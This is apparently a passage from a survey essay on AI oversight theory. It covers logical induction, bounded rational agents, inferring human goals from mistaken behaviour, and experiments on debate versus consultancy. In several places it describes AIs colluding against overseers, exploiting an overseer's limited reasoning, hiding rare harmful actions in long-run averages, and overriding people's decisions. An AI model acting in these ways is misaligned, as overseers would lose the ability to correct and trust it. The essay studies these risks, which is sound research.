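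A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover establishes that A or B holds but never proves or refutes either one. Ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5, and together are worth at least $10 under every remaining way of labelling the sentences true or false. The criterion therefore also constrains the prices of sentences that are never proved or refuted.

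### Finding each day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It first lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every possible time limit and cutting off programs that overrun. On day n it runs each of the first n traders on the list with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling back any trade that could lose more than the budget. Then it adds up all the trades, giving less weight to larger budgets and to traders further down the list.

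The result is a single large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed share of that trader's deals and can lose at most $2 in total on the deals it copies from other traders.

Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose there is one sentence and the firm consists of two traders with equal weight. At a price of p dollars, one trader buys 2 × (0.9 − p) tickets and the other buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.4 of a ticket and the second sells 0.4, so the firm as a whole does not trade.

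With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist as long as each trader's orders change gradually as prices change. The firm may still buy at $1 or sell at $0, but it cannot profit from that. The algorithm tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. These gains total at most $1 over all time, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

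Gradual orders also prevent paradoxes of self-reference. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, no price would balance their orders. If their orders change gradually with the price, they stop trading at some price. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

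### What the prices learn

A logical inductor's prices eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices are coherent, so theorems end up at $1 and contradictions at $0. A logical inductor therefore approaches the omniscient ideal over time but may not reach it on any particular day.

No program could start out logically omniscient. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that probabilities giving every truth of arithmetic the value 1 can't be defined in the language of arithmetic. Such a definition would also define arithmetical truth, which a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski rules out. If they require certainty only about provable statements, the probabilities can be defined, but no program can compute them.

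Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve in a useless way, for example by giving theorems probability 0 until the prover lists them. The second property, learning patterns before anyone has proved them, is more valuable. If a fast program can write out a series of theorems, one per day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is.

For example, suppose a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The claim "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but confirming it might take 2^n days. Traders who bet on the pattern profit each time the prover confirms a case, unless the price is already close to $1. Prices for new cases must therefore eventually be near $1 long before the prover reaches them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's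 unproved results after verifying enough of them.

If no efficient trader can exploit a pattern, the price approaches the fraction of cases that are true. For "the nth digit of π is a 7", the price approaches 10 cents for a contract that pays $1, provided the digits are hard to predict. Savage wanted a sensible person to be able to bet this way.

Suppose an overseer receives a series of programs with longer and longer inputs, and a fifth of them have one bad input. If no efficient method can pick out the flawed ones, a logical inductor's probability that a given program has a bad input approaches 20% as the series continues. That is the right probability for a reasoner with her resources, although standard theory counts it as incoherent.

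The third property is trust in one's own later beliefs. An inductor learns to set today's price close to its average forecast of its later price, so it doesn't expect further thought to move the price in a particular direction. This alone would be a weak kind of trust. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% and is certain that tomorrow she will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Her average forecast for tomorrow is also 50%, but she plainly doesn't trust herself. They prove a stronger property that excludes this case. Roughly:

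P_now(statement, given that P_later(statement) > p) ≥ p

This resembles the condition under which Skyrms allows thought alone to change a person's opinions. Skyrms's agent has to assume the condition holds, whereas a logical inductor learns to satisfy something close to it. But the theorem covers only the inductor's own later prices, not opinions that a skilled advocate has shaped.

Löb's theorem prevents formal proof systems from fully trusting themselves, and it causes the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. A logical inductor avoids the problem because it refers to its later prices only with limited precision. For example, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its later price is below 50 cents. The inductor gives the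 sentence a probability near zero if it conditions on that price being exactly 50 cents, but about 50% if it conditions on the price being extremely close to 50 cents.

### Choosing by track record

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent that calculates expected utilities from the inductor's prices and picks the best option fails because of the difficulty with counterfactuals. If the agent never takes the $10 bill, bets on what would have happened had it done so never pay out, so traders have no incentive to correct a wrong price. Random choices would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require them. They point out that minimising regret, the usual aim of agents that randomise, can mean minimising the rewards the agent actually receives.

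Their bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) does not use counterfactuals at all. It faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees only the reward it gets. It also consults hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a BRIA if it meets three conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
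2. If an efficient hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by taking the option it recommends.
3. The agent may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if its record is bad, meaning that the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests falls without limit.

If the agent's estimates are too high, it breaks the first condition. If they are too low, some reliable hypothesis will give a higher estimate, and that hypothesis's record will give the agent no reason to reject it.

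In the repeated π bet, round t offers a choice between a sure amount x and the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the digits are unpredictable, the average reward exceeds this promise, so the estimate must also reach 0.5. The agent therefore has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. Unless it can predict digits of π, it can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

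In the adversarial offer, a hypothesis can recommend the sure 1/2 and promise 1/2. That promise always holds, so the agent has to earn at least 1/2 on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must learn to take the sure 1/2 almost every time. The other option would have paid 1 in those rounds, but this doesn't enter the calculation, so the contradiction disappears.

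Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its money, but it receives a small allowance each round and can eventually bid again. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is permanently excluded. The average allowance per round falls to zero, which prevents the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run.

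According to the folk theorem in the same paper, two BRIAs that play a game repeatedly can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed choice. Neither averages less than that guaranteed amount in the long run. In the dilemma with two copies, each agent can guarantee itself $1,000 by defecting. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate every time, for $1,000,000 each, or to cooperate in only 1% of rounds and defect in the rest, for an average of $10,990 each.

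In ordinary repeated games, fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation, but a BRIA considers only the current round. The theorem shows that such agents can cooperate, but not that they will. This is a reason for caution about safety schemes that rely on rivalry between AIs, because rivals that cooperate could collude against the overseer.

### What an alignment proposal would gain

A model that treats the human as a bounded reasoner could represent what oversight is for. An overseer who had already read a program's code could still learn something by testing it. The buyer in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's information market could learn from a seller who points out a deduction she had missed. In an assistance game, the human could know her own goals exactly and still be unsure what they imply for a particular plan.

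Bounded reasoning could also help on the AI's side. An agent that trusted its future estimates as a logical inductor does would not expect further thought to raise or lower them on average. Under utility indifference, it would therefore not expect to gain from a correction that no longer matched its estimates. Designers would still have to keep the correction up to date.

Garrabrant and colleagues expected that their inductors could already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for omniscient reasoners in game theory, economics and theoretical models of AI. They also hoped that scientists could design more reliable systems by relating practical shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well. Prover-estimator debate uses a similar standard, since Bob's probabilities need only be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth.

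*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) brings up logical induction in a discussion of AI agents that can read each other's source code. One example is FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, and the proof system can verify this. Löb's theorem, which also leads the five-and-ten agent astray, then implies that such a proof exists.

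A version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length also cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough, but nobody has yet worked out a practical figure for that limit. Both versions either find a proof or don't, with no intermediate degrees of confidence. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor to form a probability that the other will cooperate before any proof is available. This would give the agent a way to form beliefs, but it is not yet a scheme for oversight. Levine also warns that transparent agents could collude against the people they work for.

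These theories are also hard to use as models of an overseer whose AI can out-compute her, because they protect a reasoner from strategies that need less computation than the reasoner has. The logical induction algorithm runs all the traders it guards against, so it needs more computing time than any of them. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, a BRIA that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit. The overseer's AI may therefore be able to exploit her beliefs even if no weaker program can.

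### Slow learning and dangerous tests

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One reason is that the logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited gains by traders. A trader can gain only a finite amount over a million days, so a designer could set the prices for the first million days at random and still have a logical inductor.

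No program can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose one could compute, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. The price of a non-theorem settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would fall outside the margin on some later day, showing that the sentence is not a theorem. Checking smaller and smaller margins while searching for a proof would then reveal whether any given sentence is a theorem, and no program can do that for arithmetic.

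The search for prices is also extremely slow. With only 40 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^80 possible lists of prices, and the algorithm may have to check each one against up to 2^40 ways of labelling the sentences true or false. It also cannot focus its computation on an important question, such as whether a particular program is safe.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply by comparing their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run. Practical methods that combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones share its basic idea and often work well. The researchers suggest a similar approach for logic, with a limited subject, a small set of fast traders and approximate prices, but they had not tested it.

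Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh raise objections that would remain even with unlimited computing power. They first object that logical induction doesn't account for the structure of "some" and "every", so it doesn't relate the price of "5 has property P" to the price of "some number has property P". This goes too far, because for theories of arithmetic the prover also lists the statement that the first of these sentences implies the second. Once prices settle, the second is therefore priced at least as high as the first.

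But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their inductor may never become certain that every number has a property, even if it verifies the property for each number in turn. If a program accepts inputs of any length and no single proof covers them all, the price of "this program is safe on every input" could stay below $1 forever even though the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues say this limitation is unavoidable because no computable method can overcome it and also have the other properties they want.

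Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the prices depend on one set of axioms, and that the theory gives no reason to trust those axioms. They add that the theory is hard to extend beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested that the sentences could describe other things, such as the individual bits of a webcam image, but left that idea for later work.

The BRIA construction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests, so each round is much cheaper. But it may need a great many rounds, and the tests themselves can do harm. As an example of an allowance, Oesterheld and colleagues give the ith hypothesis on the list 1/(n × i²) in round n. A more generous allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets their conditions. Suppose the agent faces the adversarial offer and already expects 0.5. The first hypothesis on the list always recommends the bad option and promises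 1, and a useful hypothesis is in tenth place:

| Allowance in round n | Tests of the bad hypothesis in a million rounds | Rounds before the tenth hypothesis can bid 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | About 26 | About 3 × 10^21 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | About 4,000 | About 660 |

An agent that tests new hypotheses sooner also tests bad ones more often. With either allowance, the tests become rarer but never stop. Each bad test loses only 0.5 in the adversarial offer, but if a test means deploying a flawed program, even one could be a disaster. Designers may choose which hypotheses the agent considers, but they can exclude the dangerous ones only if they know which recommendations are dangerous, and they can't know this about a program whose flaw they haven't found.

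Oesterheld and colleagues ask only that an agent learn to choose well over a series of problems. They don't claim to guide any single decision, and they argue that no theory could tell a bounded reasoner at what odds to bet on a particular conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing time on any given problem. A BRIA that meets the π bet for the first time may take either option, and an overseer with one program to approve could meet the criterion whatever she decided.

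Even in a long series, the criterion depends on averages, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent gets the worst possible reward in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million rounds, these six rounds have lowered its average reward by at most six millionths, and the effect shrinks towards zero as the series continues. An AI that misbehaved only in such rounds would barely affect its overseer's long-run record, however much harm it did.

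Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an older alternative, bounded optimality, which defines the rational agent as the best program that a given machine can run. This definition doesn't rely on a long series of choices, so it can apply to an agent that will make only one. Oesterheld and colleagues object that such a program is generally hard to design. The designer has to work out which program is best, and may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference.

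## Can errors in human reasoning be modelled and corrected?

Logical inductors and bounded rational agents meet standards designed for limited reasoners, but people often fall short of even those standards. An AI that learns an overseer's goals from her behaviour could serve those goals without copying her errors if it could tell which of her choices were mistakes. Some researchers think a reasonable model of human error would make this possible, while others argue that behaviour alone can never separate a person's goals from her mistakes.

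### One choice, two explanations

In the reward-modelling example, the overseer valued a plain program at 10. The rival program would have been worth 13 without its hidden flaw, and she valued it at 12, so she chose it about 88% of the time. Suppose an AI watches her choices and knows about the flaw. It could explain her valuation in two ways:

- **A good goal and a missed inference.** She considers the flaw a disaster, worth −113, but she didn't find it and put its chance at 1 in 113. Her valuation is 13 − 113/113 = 12.
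- **A different goal and no missed inference.** She worked out everything the code does and hardly minds the flaw, which is worth −1 to her. Her valuation is 13 − 1 = 12.

Both explanations predict the same choices with the same frequencies. But if she missed the flaw, the rival program is worth −100 to her and the AI should discard it, whereas if she hardly minds the flaw, the AI should use it. An AI that assumes she is logically omniscient has to conclude that she hardly minds the flaw, because an omniscient person would have noticed it, so the AI will mistake her oversights for preferences.

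More observations seem to help, but they can still leave her goals unclear. Suppose she also sees a program with the same flaw in plain view and firmly rejects it. She evidently minds flaws, but the AI could still assume that she minds the ones she can see and hardly minds those too well hidden to find. A builder who only wants a house to pass inspection has goals like this.

### Why simplicity does not help

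Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her skill and biases and turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does, so every reward function fits her behaviour. Whatever the AI does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half of the worst possible loss.

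Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such description also yields the person's behaviour, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then turn the behaviour into one of these pairs:

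- a planner that ignores goals, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does

If the true description takes a million bits and the extra lines take 200, each of these pairs takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pairs are much shorter than the true description, which also has to specify which parts of her behaviour reflect her goals and which are mistakes. For example, it would have to include why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Their argument doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. An AI therefore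 can't use simplicity to determine whether a person is pursuing her goal competently or pursuing the opposite goal perversely.

Evidence from inside a person's head might distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In one example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Someone could tell which from her steps of reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step represented.

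Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and that it can't derive these assumptions from observation. They don't consider this hopeless, since people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. The result rules out learning people's goals with no assumptions, and the dispute is about whether modest assumptions are true and sufficient.

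They also warn about an AI that models human error well. If it concludes that a person plans badly, it can serve her inferred goals better by taking decisions away from her. This could weaken the incentive to defer that makes assistance games attractive.

### People modelled as imperfect planners

One approach specifies how people err and infers everything else. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who hold false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate rewards. In the model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience.

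Suppose someone values a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut shop at 6, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it. When the café is five steps away and the shop three, the café counts for 10/6 = 1.67 and the shop for 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. Two steps later, the café counts for 10/4 = 2.5 and the shop for 6/2 = 3, so she goes in for a doughnut. An AI that assumed she planned consistently would conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

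Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise are, given a person's path. In one test, the person ended up at the doughnut shop in two of three episodes, but took a long detour to avoid it in the other. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. In another test, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single path, and the program's three leading explanations matched theirs.

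This shows that a program can reason about motives roughly as people do. It doesn't show that the program or the people are right, because the person in the episodes was fictional and the program's answers were judged against other people's opinions. The model also covers only empirical ignorance, such as not knowing that a noodle shop has closed. It doesn't include anyone who has all the facts but fails to draw a conclusion from them.

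Modelling the wrong kind of error can make matters worse. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who allows a month for a paper, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline. An AI that attributed the delay to impatience instead of bad forecasting might infer that the student enjoys working through the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

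A person's mistakes can help an AI infer her preferences if it knows what kind of error she makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of how much the rewards beyond it are worth, while an optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

Uncertainty can also help an observer learn a person's preferences, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies yes-or-no decisions. Suppose approving a clean program is worth 10 to the overseer and approving a flawed one is worth −90. She will approve whenever she puts the chance of a flaw below 10%. An observer who knows her probabilities can infer from this threshold that a flaw matters nine times as much to her as a clean program. An omniscient overseer would approve every clean program and reject every flawed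 one, even if flaws mattered only half as much to her, so her decisions wouldn't reveal how much they mattered. The paper proves that, when decisions are uncertain enough, an observer can identify a person's exact preferences even if she doesn't decide optimally.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn the errors for itself. They simulated 12 kinds of planner on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planners were impatient, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead, which the researchers used to model limited computation. Half of the planners also acted with random noise. A neural network had to infer the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour.

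To escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that a planner errs in the same way on similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions. Either the AI knew the true goals in 7,000 of the examples, or it started from a model of an optimal planner and adjusted it to fit. The table gives the reward the AI would earn by acting on what it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum:

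| What the AI assumed | Average of all 12 planners | Short-sighted planner | Short-sighted planner with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan optimally | 67.0 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| People plan optimally, with noise | 79.7 | 77.0 | 90.8 |
| Errors learned, some goals known | 89.5 | 81.0 | 95.6 |
| Errors learned, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| Errors learned from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

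Learning the errors improved results by an average of 7 to 10 points over the better fixed assumption. It helped little with the noiseless short-sighted planner, the closest of the 12 to a bounded reasoner. Using a neural network also reduced performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning model earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for a network that had learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss was much larger than the benefit, though in these figures the two are similar in size.

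The last row is the clearest experimental illustration of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The AI with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing of the goals. On new grids, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Predicting people's behaviour well is therefore poor evidence that an AI has inferred their goals correctly.

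### Modelling what the overseer believed

Lang and Forré model an overseer whose feedback reflects the features she believes a behaviour has, which may differ from its actual features. They suggest modelling her beliefs and interpreting her feedback as a response to those beliefs.

Suppose she scores programs directly. Let w be the value of a program's useful work and f the value of the flaw. She gives the program with the hidden flaw 12, believing the flaw's strength to be 1/113, and she gives a program with the same flaw in plain view −100:

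- Hidden flaw: w + f/113 = 12
- Visible flaw: w + f = −100

The only solution is w = 13 and f = −113, so the AI can work out that the program she scored at 12 is really worth 13 − 113 = −100 to her. If it had assumed she was omniscient, it would have had to use w + f = 12 for the program with the hidden flaw, which contradicts the other equation.

Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the uncertainty that remains after an evaluator has given all her feedback. To find it, one identifies the changes to the feature values that would leave her feedback the same and works out how they would affect the true returns. In one of their examples, an evaluator judges four pieces of code and never notices a vulnerability. Any value for vulnerabilities then fits her feedback, and the AI might conclude that she likes them. If she also judges code with a vulnerability she does notice, the ambiguity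 disappears, even though she still misses the first one.

A belief model is complete when no ambiguity remains. This holds if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that the human evaluator has believed in at some point. This condition is far weaker than omniscience, because the evaluator has to notice each kind of harmful feature only sometimes.

The AI doesn't need the human's exact belief model either. Another model covers the true one if, whatever her values are, it can reproduce both her feedback and the true returns. Suppose she thinks only of "flaws", while the AI distinguishes crashes from data leaks. The AI's model covers hers if the strength of a flaw, real or believed, is always the sum of the strengths of the crash and the leak. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is complete, any values that reproduce her feedback also give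 the correct returns. However, a covering model can leave more ambiguity. Here the AI would need to see her react to a crash and to a leak, since it doesn't know that she values them equally.

### Who would supply the missing knowledge

The equations solve the problem only because the AI knew three things in advance: roughly what she had noticed, that the program she scored at 12 had the flaw, and that a flaw is equally bad for her whether or not she can see it. The last is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann require.

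In this example, the AI needs only a rough estimate of what she noticed. If it assumed she had put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 50, it would get w = 14.3 and f = −114.3, and the flawed program would still come out at −100. It is harder to do without the knowledge that the flaw is there. Somebody has to make the inference the overseer missed, so the method requires whoever lists the features to do that reasoning instead of her.

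Lang and Forré propose giving that job to an AI model and reading the features from its internal activations. They acknowledge that the model would have to be very capable, since a person may care whether a mathematical conjecture is true. They suggest imitating the overseer's beliefs by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. Developers would use the imitation to fit the feature values to her feedback, and then apply those values to the full model's features.

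Lang and Forré call the imitation the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. A model told to think like a person might still represent the flaw internally. The features taken to be the person's beliefs would then reflect the truth instead, and the method would again treat the overseer as omniscient. As evidence for this concern, they cite findings that researchers can sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's activations even when its output is false. As evidence against it, they cite a model trained to predict human behaviour, which developed activations that predict human brain activity. A flaw hidden behind a one-way function might not appear in any model's activations.

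### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even small errors in a model of a person can badly distort the reward function inferred from that person's behaviour. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the AI is slightly wrong about how a person discounts the future, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one, which they describe as very large.

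For example, suppose someone is indifferent between keeping 1,000 points now and exchanging them for a benefit one step later. If her discount factor is 0.99, the benefit is worth 1,000/0.99, or about 1,010 points, to her. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.98 will infer about 1,020. If the goals that matter are worth only a few points, this error of about 10 is larger than their value, and it grows with the amount she moves between steps.

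Skalse and Abate prove the same for small errors about what the person's actions lead to. But the AI can be completely wrong about how noisy her choices are and still rank policies correctly. This is a problem for the usual noisy-rational model of human error, because it allows for noise but ignores mistakes about what actions lead to, such as missed consequences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theory and concludes that nobody can realistically remove all such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

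These are worst cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct people who behave almost exactly as the AI assumes and whose goals it still gets badly wrong. They consider such people unlikely, because the construction changes behaviour at precisely the points in the data. For better-behaved cases they prove:

Expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the person and the model

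The number c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on her goals. If c is 0.5 and the gap is 0.01, the limit is 0.04, and halving the gap halves the limit. Hong and colleagues report that small gaps did not lead to large errors in their tests, which used simulated biases and data from real people and included the game Lunar Lander.

Their assumption fails, however, for a flaw that the overseer never notices. She makes the same choices whether the flaw is worth −1 or −113 to her, so c is zero and the limit disappears. A better model of her choices would not help, because they contain no information about how much the flaw matters to her.

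### Recent tests and the evidence still missing

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try a simpler correction for language models. A second model estimates the probability D that a human preference reflects a known bias, and training gives that preference this weight:

Weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The threshold t and the steepness k are adjustable. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a preference with D = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. The researchers used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one of 205 questions and the other of 30,000 test cases. They labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. They report that models trained with the correction chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated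 tasks.

This is encouraging for textbook biases, but the labels were simulated, and the researchers used questions with known answers to choose t and k. The method also needs a detector that can recognise the mistake. If the overseer approves a program because she missed a well-hidden flaw, the detector has to find that flaw before it can discount her approval.

A more decisive experiment would use real people whose goals the researchers know, for example because participants are paid by a fixed rule. Participants would judge programs with planted flaws, some obvious and some requiring long chains of reasoning to find. An AI that didn't know the payment rule would try to infer the penalty for a flaw from their judgements. The researchers would then test it on new kinds of flaw. If the inferred penalties stayed close to the real ones, modest assumptions about human error would be enough for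 such tasks. If the AI predicted the judgements well but got the penalties wrong, as Shah and colleagues' network did when it started from scratch, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would be a practical one.

The experiment would also have to continue after a second AI is trained on the inferred goals. That AI would have a reason to write programs with the flaws that the model of human error handles worst, so a model that was accurate for ordinary programs might fail for these.

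## Do rival AIs supply the reasoning a judge lacks?

All the methods in the previous section for correcting human error needed someone to make the inference the overseer had missed. Debate and market proposals give that job to a rival AI, which earns a reward for changing the overseer's mind. How well this works may depend on whether she lacks evidence or reasoning. A rival can quote evidence, but it has to turn reasoning into an argument she can follow and check.

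Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this baseline is too easy to beat, because anyone would expect a judge who always hears both sides to do better than one who often hears only the wrong side. When nothing is hidden from the judge, comparing debate with her unaided judgement is more informative.

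### Judges who lacked evidence

The early studies mostly hid a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, write that debate beat consultancy in this setting, but that its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters finding the right quotation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge also saw the story only through quotations.

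A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton included tasks with no hidden text, such as logic puzzles and school mathematics. According to *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, debate did slightly better than consultancy on these tasks, but only one of four judges did better with debate than unaided.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and again did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a lone advocate argues for one side. The judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant argued against what they already believed. Among judges who started with the mainstream scientific view, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

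In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the main debate condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

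These percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The groups ended 9 points apart, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, and the debate group started lower. The trial is therefore better evidence that people improve after reading a debate than it is that debate works better than consultancy.

People who run such debates could also use judges' confidence to decide which answers to trust. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 75% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only about a quarter of their judgements. When several people's answers were combined by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

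The judges in Carro and colleagues' study mainly lacked evidence, even though the researchers hid no document from them. A judge who has never heard of supersonic airliners can't work out by reasoning whether they carried passengers, so she can only decide which debater's story sounds more plausible.

Language models benefited less reliably when they judged the same debates. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces the human judge with a cheaper AI can't assume the human results carry over.

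### Judges who could see everything

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 100 school mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong answer. Some of the debaters had a calculator, and the judge did not. The benchmark measures how much a procedure favours honesty:

Score = 2 × (P(true answer), when an AI argues for it − P(false answer), when an AI argues for that)

The judge assigns both probabilities. The maximum score is 2, and an AI that could convince the judge equally well of either answer would score 0.

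| Procedure | Score | Difference between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate beat consultancy by a wide margin but improved only modestly on the judge alone, raising the judge's average probability for the right answer from 81% to about 85%. Unlike the single argument, consultancy lets the judge ask questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that this exchange made this judge easier to manipulate.

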